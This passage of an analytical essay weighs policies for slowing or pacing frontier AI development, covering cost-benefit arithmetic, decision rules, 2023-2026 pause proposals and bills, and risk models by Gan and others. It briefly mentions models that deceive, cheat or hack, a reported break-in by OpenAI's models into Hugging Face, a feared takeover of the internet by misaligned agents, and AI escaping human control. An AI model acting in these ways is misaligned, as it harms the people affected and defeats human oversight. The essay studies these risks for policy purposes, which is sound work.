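p = 0.1 / (0.1 × 180) ≈ 0.56%

If the probability is 0.4%, roughly the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament, the measure is not quite worth its cost. At 3%, the median of the tournament's AI experts, it is worth more than five times its cost, and at 10%, the median in the latest survey of AI researchers, 18 times.

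The assumed reduction in risk matters as much as the probability of catastrophe. If the measure removed a hundredth of the risk, the break-even probability would rise to 5.6%, and an estimate of 3% would no longer justify it. If it removed a fifth, the break-even probability would fall to 0.28%, and all three estimates would justify the measure. Researchers have asked thousands of people how likely a catastrophe is, but have asked far fewer how much a given policy would reduce the risk.

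The same arithmetic shows how costly a mistake would be. The table gives the gain or loss per person, in years of income, from adopting the measure. In the last column, the measure backfires, perhaps because it moves AI development to less careful countries.

| Risk without the measure | Measure cuts the risk by a tenth | Measure raises the risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | −0.03 | −0.17 |
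| 3% | +0.44 | −0.64 |
| 10% | +1.7 | −1.9 |

If the measure works, officials have a good case for adopting it even if they can't choose between the three estimates. Adopting it would waste about ten days' income per person if the risk is 0.4%, whereas rejecting it would give up a benefit worth 1.7 years' income if the risk is 10%. Decision theorists call it "minimax regret" to choose the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Officials can follow this rule without settling on one probability, though they still have to choose the range.

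If the measure might backfire, the same rule leads to rejecting it, because the worst mistake would then be to adopt it when the risk is 10% and have it backfire. This is too cautious if backfiring is unlikely. At a 10% risk, the measure is worth adopting on average if it is more than about 53% likely to cut the risk rather than raise it. At a 3% risk, the threshold is about 59%. Uncertainty about whether a restriction would help can therefore be a stronger objection to it than uncertainty about the probability of catastrophe.

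Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help on balance even if the risk were negligible. The 1% measure fails this test unless its other benefits, such as preventing cyberattacks, are enough to justify it. The test is a good way to find policies that people with very different views can support. But a government that adopted only such policies would give existential risk no weight, because each policy would be worth adopting anyway.

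Governments could also pay now for the ability to act later. *Radical Optionality* argues that they will need years to build the institutions to oversee very powerful AI, so they can't wait until it exists to start. If this preparation cost a hundredth as much as the 1% measure and removed a hundredth of the risk, it would break even at about 0.06%, well below all three estimates.

### Maximin and precaution

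Officials who follow the maximin rule choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, so they do not need probabilities.

Maximin gives a strange answer here, because humanity might die out with or without the 1% measure, and extinction after ten years of extra costs is slightly worse than extinction without them. An official who applied the rule strictly would therefore reject the measure whether the risk was 0.4%, 3% or 10%. The same official would accept almost any price for a measure that made extinction impossible, even if the risk were one in a trillion.

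In *Maximin*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule, which favors the policy with the least bad worst case, "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it would probably make people worse off. He finds it attractive under four conditions. One is that the worst outcomes are very bad and not improbable. In that case, though, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may recommend the same policy. The rule adds more under Knightian uncertainty, when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. According to the publisher's summary of his book *Averting Catastrophe*, the rule may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is too disastrous to contemplate.

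If forecasts of an AI catastrophe have no basis, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, officials face something close to Knightian uncertainty, and Sunstein's exception could justify drastic restrictions, which they oppose. The best reply is that restrictions also have terrible worst cases, such as a war to enforce a ban or a pandemic that better AI would have stopped. If both options could end in extinction, maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

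The precautionary principle has a similar problem. In its strongest form, it puts the burden of proof on people who create a potential risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that serious harm is likely. Sunstein (2003) objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk. The 1% measure would leave people with less to spend on medical care and might delay new treatments. An official who applied the principle consistently could neither adopt the measure nor leave AI unregulated.

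Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defends a narrower principle for catastrophes, partly because people and politicians can neglect very large losses, and partly because risks with known probabilities differ from uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown. Officials who accepted this principle would probably adopt the 1% measure at all three estimates, since losing 1% of income is not a catastrophe. But they would need to set a minimum plausibility, which is itself a rough probability, to avoid paying the same amount to prevent a one-in-a-billion danger.

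Strong precaution puts the burden of proof on the people who develop a technology, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor put it on the people who want to restrict it. When there is little evidence either way, the side with the burden of proof loses, so the choice of rule can decide the policy before anyone has examined the risk.

### Who chooses the risks

Whichever rule a government follows, someone has to decide how much a life is worth, which estimates to take seriously and which disasters to consider. Cremer and Kemp object to the people who have been making these choices. Most researchers on existential risk work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. Very rich donors fund much of their research, and some of the researchers advise governments.

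Cremer and Kemp think these researchers' calculations make personal values look objective. Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe depends partly on his view of humanity's potential, but journalists have repeatedly reported it as the chance of extinction. Researchers may also rank AI above climate change partly because they know less about AI, and a complete story of how everyone dies is easier to imagine when few facts contradict it.

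Cremer and Kemp also worry about what governments do when they are afraid. The United States adopted the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It also let the president order a nuclear attack alone, because it feared sudden nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which death tolls were higher where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. This doesn't prove that the powers caused the deaths, because badly run governments may both use more emergency powers and respond worse to disasters.

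Narayanan and Kapoor share this fear of emergency powers, which makes them wary of restricting AI. Cremer and Kemp, however, complain that researchers dismiss bans and moratoriums as infeasible without giving good arguments. People who distrust the probabilities for similar reasons can therefore disagree about whether to restrict the technology.

Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to help decide, through surveys and through assemblies that discuss the evidence and vote. They argue that a diverse group makes fewer mistakes than a small group of experts, and that voters are unlikely to tolerate a large risk to their own lives. An assembly seems well suited to deciding how much people should give up to reduce a danger. It is less suited to estimating the danger, since the public's answers depend heavily on whether researchers ask for odds or percentages. But the members wouldn't have to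 agree on an estimate. They could say whether they would pay 1% of their income for ten years to cut the risk by a tenth if it were 0.4%, 3% or 10%. If they gave the same answer at all three levels, the government could act on it without waiting for the forecasters to agree.

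## What slowing and governing a technology mean

The 1% measure was defined only by its price and its effect. A government adopting a real measure would have to decide what developers must stop doing, for how long, and who would check compliance. People who say they want a slowdown give very different answers to these questions.

### Kinds of restraint

Suppose that a company trains a more capable AI model every six months, and lawmakers want to restrain it.

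- A *ban* forbids an activity for good. The company could never build a system that outperforms people at everything, for example, though it could go on improving weaker ones.
- A *pause* stops a defined activity for a set time or until someone meets a condition. The company might train nothing beyond its current model for a year and then resume.
- A *conditional halt* begins only when a model reaches a stated level of capability. The company would train as usual until a model could help a novice make a pathogen, say, and then stop until it could show that its safeguards worked.
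- A *speed limit* stretches the time between models, perhaps from six months to nine, without stopping work.
- A *safety standard* applies to every model but seriously delays only a company that fails it.
- *Differential development* means speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology. The company might move half its engineers to safety work. In Leigh's model, this adds to society's defences, while a pause stops additions to dangerous capability.

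"Pacing" usually means speed limits and conditional halts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Altman drew the same distinction in September, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, but accepted that pacing makes progress slower than it could be.

### Where slowing and governing overlap

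A mandatory test can slow the development of a technology. Suppose a company releases a new model every six months, and a law then requires a month of outside testing before each release. If the company can train its next model while the testers examine this one, each release comes a month later, but the interval between releases is still six months. If it has to wait for the result before it starts training, the interval grows to seven months and it produces about 14% fewer models a year.

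A pause needs something like a regulator. If laboratories agree not to train anything more powerful than a certain model, someone has to decide whether a smaller model trained on better data counts as more powerful. Someone also has to check what is running in the data centres and announce when the pause is over.

A strict enough standard amounts to a ban. If the law demands proof that a superintelligent system would stay under human control, and nobody knows how to prove it, nobody can legally build one. Conversely, a ban with conditions for lifting it works like a standard. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, published a statement calling for a "prohibition" on superintelligence. The prohibition would end once there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and strong public support for it, so it is a pause that might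 last forever. The bill from Sanders and Casar would outlaw such systems permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### Was there a use for the time in 2023?

The Future of Life Institute had also published the best-known call for a pause, an open letter in March 2023. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed it and that Amodei and Altman did not. AI ethics researchers, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, objected that the letter focused on hypothetical threats and ignored existing misuse of AI.

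Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so researchers couldn't have studied these problems in them. Amodei compares the attempt to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in these ways. He believes the risk would fall greatly if researchers had an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability and spent it on alignment, which means making systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

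The letter's signatories asked laboratories to use the pause to write shared safety protocols for independent experts to audit, and to work with governments on regulators, liability rules and funding for safety research. People can start this work before a model misbehaves. Amodei's plan now depends on similar institutions, including outside evaluators and common safety standards. His argument is strong against a 2023 pause for alignment experiments but weak against one for building institutions, although six months would have been very little time to build them.

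Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare* reports that in May 2023 OpenAI's Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever suggested that companies might collectively agree to limit how fast AI capability grows. They wanted an international body to inspect the most powerful systems. But they thought that stopping development would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports that they also warned against applying similar standards to much weaker technology.

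### From pausing to pacing

By the middle of 2026, AI systems were doing much of the work of building their successors, and proposals began to focus on this. In June, Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause development. Scientific American found the suggestion short on specifics, though Anthropic mentioned arms-control agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. In July, employees of AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". According to a commenter on the AI Futures blog, more than 1,300 signed it because AI may be able to develop its successors unaided within a year or two.

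In August the AI Futures Project set out four options for the US government. A commenter on AI Futures says the options begin with rules on how companies allocate computing power, followed by building the capacity for audits, and only later by regulation according to risk. Under the default version of the third option, only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier could do AI research or help with it.

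Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект* reports that he considered international agreements to ban clearly dangerous uses, test models jointly before release, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and, hardest of all, slow development broadly or pause it temporarily. He thought a broad slowdown or pause was unlikely soon because governments could not easily verify it and one might cheat.

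Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, applies only to a pause that leaves those states out. The others, that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely, would count even against a pause that everyone joined. Mowshowitz wants him to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. The request is fair, because better verification could ease worries about cheating but would not persuade someone who thinks a universal pause is a mistake.

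### Five principles and a waiting period

The November essay proposes a law for frontier companies only. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release, and they report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block training, internal use or release.
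3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, much as banks admit supervisors.
4. A much more capable model may not help build later frontier models for 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency extends the wait. Safety work is exempt.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds unless their safety has improved to match.

The waiting period is a speed limit, the thresholds are a conditional halt, and the rest is mostly a safety standard. Amodei prefers thresholds to a cap on computing power, but he gives no values and would let an agency choose them. The thresholds would amount to a pause if the agency set them low and demanded a lot of proof, but would change very little if it set them high.

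Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes Amodei's comparison of the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction from running away. A simple model shows how this would work. During the wait, researchers have only older models to help them. If the successor takes longer to build than the wait lasts, the wait delays it by

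w × (1 − 1/k)

where *w* is the length of the wait and *k* is how many times faster the work goes with the new model than with the older ones.

| Speed of research with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait | Delay from a nine-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1 day | 8 days | 25 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 45 days | 4.5 months |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 81 days | 8 months |

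The wait has little effect on research while new models add little to it, but would slow research a lot if they began to transform it. It also limits how often the cycle of self-improvement can repeat, since each model can contribute only after the wait. The cycle could repeat about four times a year with a 90-day wait, and little more than once with the AI Futures Project's nine months.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would allow about 26 cycles a year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei may lengthen the wait, and that he thinks even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Amodei presents the wait as a small first step. That seems right, since 14 days is too short to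 hold back a process that has begun to accelerate.

It isn't obvious when any such wait should begin, because companies keep adjusting a model after its main training. A commenter on AI Futures raises this objection to the nine-month version, and also fears that capabilities would build up while developers got no real-world feedback about alignment.

Amodei has a good reason to exempt safety work. In an experiment described in Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement*, Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. But some methods that make a model more reliable also make it more capable, so an inspector would have to decide which projects qualified for the exemption.

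### A limit on how intelligent AI may become

A cap on intelligence was already being debated in early October, when Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reported on a conference of AI executives, officials and campaigners in Berkeley. Altman and Brockman made a cap OpenAI's position on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, where they argue that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding. Their limits on how far AI may exceed people could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

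OpenAI wants to define the thresholds mainly by *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and so on to the *N* words that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight words. A better model might have a lower perplexity, such as 4. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure of intelligence and thanks OpenAI for publishing its figures, which let competitors see where it stands.

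Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity cap and still make its models far more capable through reasoning. A perplexity score also doesn't show how far a model exceeds people, so someone would have to decide which score corresponds to an acceptable gap.

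Diario TI points out that the proposal relies on agreement between companies and doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei welcomed the proposal but wants the law to decide.

### The bills of December 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By 4 December there were three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive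 of the three and has no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, is the only one of the three that deals directly with pace. It would let CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities, or what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The draft also provides for safety standards, evaluators inside companies and emergency orders to halt, so its supporters can favour both slowing AI and governing it.

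The halting orders would be available almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. In September Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If he was right about the timing, most of the law would come too late to address that danger.

None of the three is law, and President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports. The accord he and several technology executives signed in September is voluntary and consists mostly of internal and external safety audits. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

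| Proposal | Proposer | Trigger | Duration | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Training a model more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Laboratories, or governments if they didn't act quickly |
| Statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Developing superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | None named |
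| Third option, August 2026 | AI Futures Project | Using a new model for AI research | Nine months after its training | US government |
| Bill, September 2026 | Sanders and Casar | Building superintelligence | Permanent | US government |
| Three-step plan, September 2026 | Amodei | No fixed trigger | Ideally an extra year or two | Companies, then governments |
| Legal waiting period, November 2026 | Amodei | Using a much more capable model to build its successors | 60 to 90 days, extendable | Government agency |
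| Capability thresholds, November 2026 | Amodei | Passing a threshold without matching safety | Until safety catches up | Government agency |
| Voluntary waiting period, November 2026 | Anthropic | Finishing a model that advances the frontier | 14 days | Anthropic |
| Limits on intelligence, November 2026 | Altman and Brockman | Reaching a capability threshold | Until safeguards are sufficient | None named |
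| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Exceeding limits on growth in capability or inputs | As CAISI decides | CAISI and the Commerce Department |

### Who gains from a slowdown

Some of the people calling for restraint have a lot of money at stake. UA.News reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's second essay. Anthropic's shares rose about 9% the day the essay appeared. Share prices can move for many reasons on a single day, but investors evidently didn't think his proposals would ruin the company.

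Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. ynet's *מנכ"ל אנתרופיק* observed in September that a company at the frontier may profit from rules that make it more expensive for rivals to catch up. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's *Global Times* accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies". Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, told *Scientific American* that he didn't think Anthropic's June proposal was "a genuine call to slow down".

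The charge that regulation favors large companies fits some rules better than others. Compulsory audits cost a small company a larger share of its revenue than a big one, although Amodei would exempt smaller companies. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier instead holds back the leader while its rivals catch up.

An agreement between companies to improve their products more slowly deserves more suspicion. As in a cartel, each could sell its current model for longer and spend less on the next, and customers would be worse off. Competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements, and Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. This objection applies more to OpenAI's plan than to his, because under OpenAI's the companies would agree on the limits among themselves. An outside agency that set the limits and published its reasons would remove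 much of the problem, though companies would still lobby it.

A proposal can be sound even if it makes its author richer. Commercial interest may explain why AI companies favour pacing over a ban, which would forbid what some of them exist to build, but it doesn't explain why Sanders and Casar want to go further. Most signatories of the 2023 letter had no AI company to protect, though Musk announced his own less than four months after he signed.

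## When slowing down lowers the risk

The proposals to pace AI assume that extra time would make people safer. It would if researchers used it to find protections that work. But people still face existing dangers during a delay, so they can end up worse off if nobody learns anything in that time.

### State risk and step risk

State risk builds up the longer people stay in a dangerous situation. Two hostile countries with missiles on alert run some chance of war every month, so a ten-year standoff is more dangerous than a one-year standoff. Step risk comes from each advance to a more capable technology, however long it takes. A company that builds a far more capable AI model may be unable to control it, and taking two years instead of one doesn't by itself change that. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), the distinction comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*,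 and Ord uses the name "transition risk" for step risk.

Suppose that developers need 18 months to get from today's models to a much more capable one. The advances along the way carry a total hazard of 0.30, and having the existing models in use adds 0.005 a month. Hazards add up, and a total hazard *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). Here

H = 0.30 + 18 × 0.005 = 0.39

so the probability is 1 − e^(−0.39), or 32%. The table shows what happens if the same work takes a year longer.

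| Plan | Step hazard | State hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.30 | 0.09 | 32% |
| 30 months, nothing learned | 0.30 | 0.15 | 36% |
| 30 months, step hazard halved | 0.15 | 0.15 | 26% |

The extra year adds 0.06 of state hazard, which is a fifth of the step hazard. The delay therefore lowers the risk only if researchers use it to cut the step hazard by more than 20%.

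This break-even doesn't depend on the overall level of danger. If both hazards were ten times smaller, the break-even would still be 20%. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.4% and someone who puts it at 10% can therefore agree that a delay would lower the risk, though they will disagree about how much the delay is worth.

How much researchers must cut the step hazard to justify waiting depends on how dangerous the wait is. If existing models carried a state hazard of 0.02 a month, the extra year would add 0.24, and researchers would have to cut the step hazard by 80% to break even. Above 0.025 a month, even eliminating the step hazard would not make up for the wait.

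### The case for going faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that people who care only about humanity's survival should often want technology to advance faster, contrary to the common assumption that faster progress means more existential risk.

Their first model contains only state risk. The hazard at any moment depends on how advanced technology is, so the total hazard is

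X = ∫ [δ(A) / s(A)] dA

where *δ(A)* is the hazard per year at technology level *A*, and *s(A)* is the speed at which technology passes through that level. Doubling the speed halves the time people spend at each level, and so halves the hazard they face there. If more advanced technology never brings the hazard close to zero, a catastrophe will happen sooner or later at any speed. If it does, people who advance faster reach safety sooner.

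Standing still is the worst policy in this model. With a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The annual hazard might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again.

The first model doesn't explain why the hazard would ever fall. In a second model, a government divides society's output between consumption and safety. As in Jones's growth model, people are willing to give up more for safety as they grow richer, so the government spends more on it. The hazard first rises with technology and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the curve economists use to describe pollution that rises and then falls as a country grows richer.

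In their illustration, the economy's capacity grows by 2% a year, and the hazard is now 0.1% a year and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity then has about a 65% chance of never destroying itself. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small because the jump skips only ten years at a hazard slightly above 0.1% a year.

The argument relies on two assumptions that are doubtful for AI. The first is that dangerous and protective technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve at a fixed pace while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival drops to zero. The second is that the government chooses the best level of safety spending, given how much it cares about the future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge Shulman and Thornley's evidence that real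 governments fall far short of this, and accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

Step risk may also depend on the speed of progress. Suppose the step hazard per month is proportional to speed raised to the power *ζ*. If *ζ* is 1, speed doesn't affect the total step hazard. If *ζ* is greater than 1, perhaps because hurried engineers skip tests, going slower makes each advance safer. In the worked example, stretching 18 months to 30 reduces the speed by 40%. With *ζ* = 2, the total step hazard falls from 0.30 to 0.18 and the probability of catastrophe from 32% to 28%, even without extra safety research. At a *ζ* of about 1.4, the delay leaves the probability of catastrophe unchanged.

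Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster progress can still lower the risk when *ζ* is somewhat above 1, if policy responds well. Their model lets one safety measure protect against many experiments, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases does. They concede that this doesn't hold for protective equipment, which every laboratory has to buy for itself.

The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate that minimizes risk is usually above zero and may be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate can be finite if haste makes each advance more dangerous, but it stays positive as long as there is any state risk.

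This is a good argument against halting all technology forever, but a weak one against delaying one technology for a year. Suppose that the world faces a 0.1% annual existential risk from other sources, which advanced AI would eliminate, and that building the AI carries a 5% step risk. A year's delay then adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile if it lets researchers cut the step risk from 5% to below 4.9%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating the use of risky technologies.

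### Finding out whether a technology is dangerous

In practice nobody knows these hazards, and one purpose of going slowly is to learn what they are. People learn by building or releasing more of a technology, and by waiting for slow effects to appear. A company that releases an AI model to ten million users will learn more than one that stops at a thousand, but it can't take back the harm if the model is dangerous. A company that stays at a thousand users for a year risks less but delays the benefits.

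Economists had usually studied only one kind of learning at a time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) describes a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman as being about learning by waiting, and a 2025 paper by Joshua Gans on the best rate of AI adoption as being about learning by doing. A government can delay adoption and decide later with better information if evidence arrives with time, but if evidence comes only from use, it will learn nothing while all use is banned.

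Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds. In their model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and in each period a company decides how far to scale it up but can never scale it back down. Compared with society, the company gains more if the technology is good or suffers less if it is bad, so it is too willing to gamble. The company knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator, but the regulator doesn't know how much more the company knows, or exactly what it stands to gain. The regulator can use taxes, caps or any mix of the two.

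Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator should cap how far the company scales the technology. The cap is the level the regulator would choose if it were in charge, using only its own information, and it moves as evidence arrives. They call this an adaptive speed limit, and show that no other policy gives society a better guaranteed result, however the company might learn and however much it might like to gamble.

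The proof first shows that no policy can guarantee society more than the regulator's own choice would, because the company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. It then shows that the cap guarantees at least this much. A company that scales up to the cap does what the regulator would have done. A company that stops below it, despite its willingness to gamble, must have seen something worrying or expect to learn something worth waiting for, and society benefits from its restraint. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the cap is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through.

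The worst-case guarantee covers only uncertainty about what the company might know or want. The regulator still has to start with a probability that the technology is bad, and one who starts at 10% will generally set a tighter cap than one who starts at 0.4%. The model also includes only one company and no foreign rival.

In the main version of Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, people can discover whether the technology is dangerous but can't make it safer. They also sketch an extension in which a bad technology may become good over time, but no faster, and perhaps more slowly, at a larger scale. They leave open who should set the limit and how to enforce it. They think the 2023 call for a pause now looks premature, because developers have since learned a great deal by scaling up AI without causing significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed that its models had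 broken into Hugging Face.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline

Safety research plays a much larger part in the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which the economist Li Gan published in November 2026. Gan points out that people who propose pacing AI promise both to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling and to keep the delay short enough that a rival doesn't take the lead. Gan asks when a regulator can guarantee both.

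The model describes a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, research on more capable models, and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%, and total computing power doubles every six months. The hazard per month is

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

where *h* is the state hazard of the current model, *k* is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, *v* is the speed of progress, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves both kinds of hazard.

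Gan applies the model to the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. The main inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project. The group estimates that, at full speed, this period would last 18 months and have a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. It also estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The 75% figure is far above the medians of 5% to 10% from surveys of AI researchers.

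The ceiling in this scenario is a hazard of 0.049 a month for three companies together. Without any safety research, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times that, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety, so the halvings would take about 17 months. The laboratory has 30 months, counting the original 18 and a year of delay. If safety research were only 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings would take all 30 months and leave no computing power for building the model. Below that productivity, no rule could both keep the hazard under the ceiling and limit the delay to a year.

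Gan also describes a plan that keeps both if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. For the first year, the laboratory works only on safety. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then follow its original schedule, a year late, with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. At 69% productivity, this leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers receive nothing for 30 months, but they lose only 13% of the value of AI services over five years, because most of that value comes in the later years, when models are better and computing power is plentiful. Gan doesn't know whether any plan would work if productivity is between 57% and 69%.

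The loss of services shrinks quickly if the regulator can be sure that research is more productive. If research is fully as productive as assumed, the plan of this kind that loses the least starts with seven and a half months of safety work. It gives up 4.1% of five-year services and also leaves an 8% risk.

The 57% and 69% thresholds don't depend on the full-speed risk being 75%. Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, lowering the ceiling in proportion, and got the same thresholds. But the ceiling alone still allows a high risk of catastrophe, 77% for a laboratory that stays exactly at it for 30 months. The risk under Gan's plan is much lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of that time.

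A regulator that sets a ceiling on the hazard doesn't know how long the delay will be, because that depends on how productive safety research is. Under one simple rule that slows development whenever the hazard reaches the ceiling, the delay is 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. If legislators choose a waiting period of fixed length instead, they know when it will end, but the risk may still be too high at that point if safety research is less productive than expected.

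### When to pause

In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. Even so, the best time to pause is usually at the beginning, when the existing model is nearly harmless and everything researchers learn will help make later models safer. After about month 16, pausing raises the risk, because the current model is already dangerous and there is little development left to make safer.

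Amodei objected to a pause in 2023 on the grounds that researchers can learn more from advanced models. Gan tests a milder form of this idea by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. In another variation, half of what researchers learn from the first model no longer applies to the last. The table shows the effect of a 12-month pause in which the laboratory moves its capability research to safety.

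| Productivity of safety research | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to pause | Risk after pausing at once | Risk after pausing in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Triples | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Constant | Half | 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Triples | Half | 9 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting for better models lowers the risk noticeably only when both changes occur together, and then by just three percentage points. If, as Amodei thinks, researchers could have learned almost nothing from the models available in 2023, a pause that year would still have been too early. But once researchers can learn something useful from the models they have, Gan's results give them little reason to wait for stronger ones.

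A pause can lower the risk even if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, a 12-month pause at the start of Gan's scenario still cuts the probability of catastrophe by almost five percentage points. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the laboratory afterwards spends less time with each of the more dangerous models. This holds only if faster progress doesn't make each advance more dangerous. If it does, the faster progress after the pause could add risk, which is why some people worry about a "compute overhang", a stock of unused computing power that developers could suddenly put to work.

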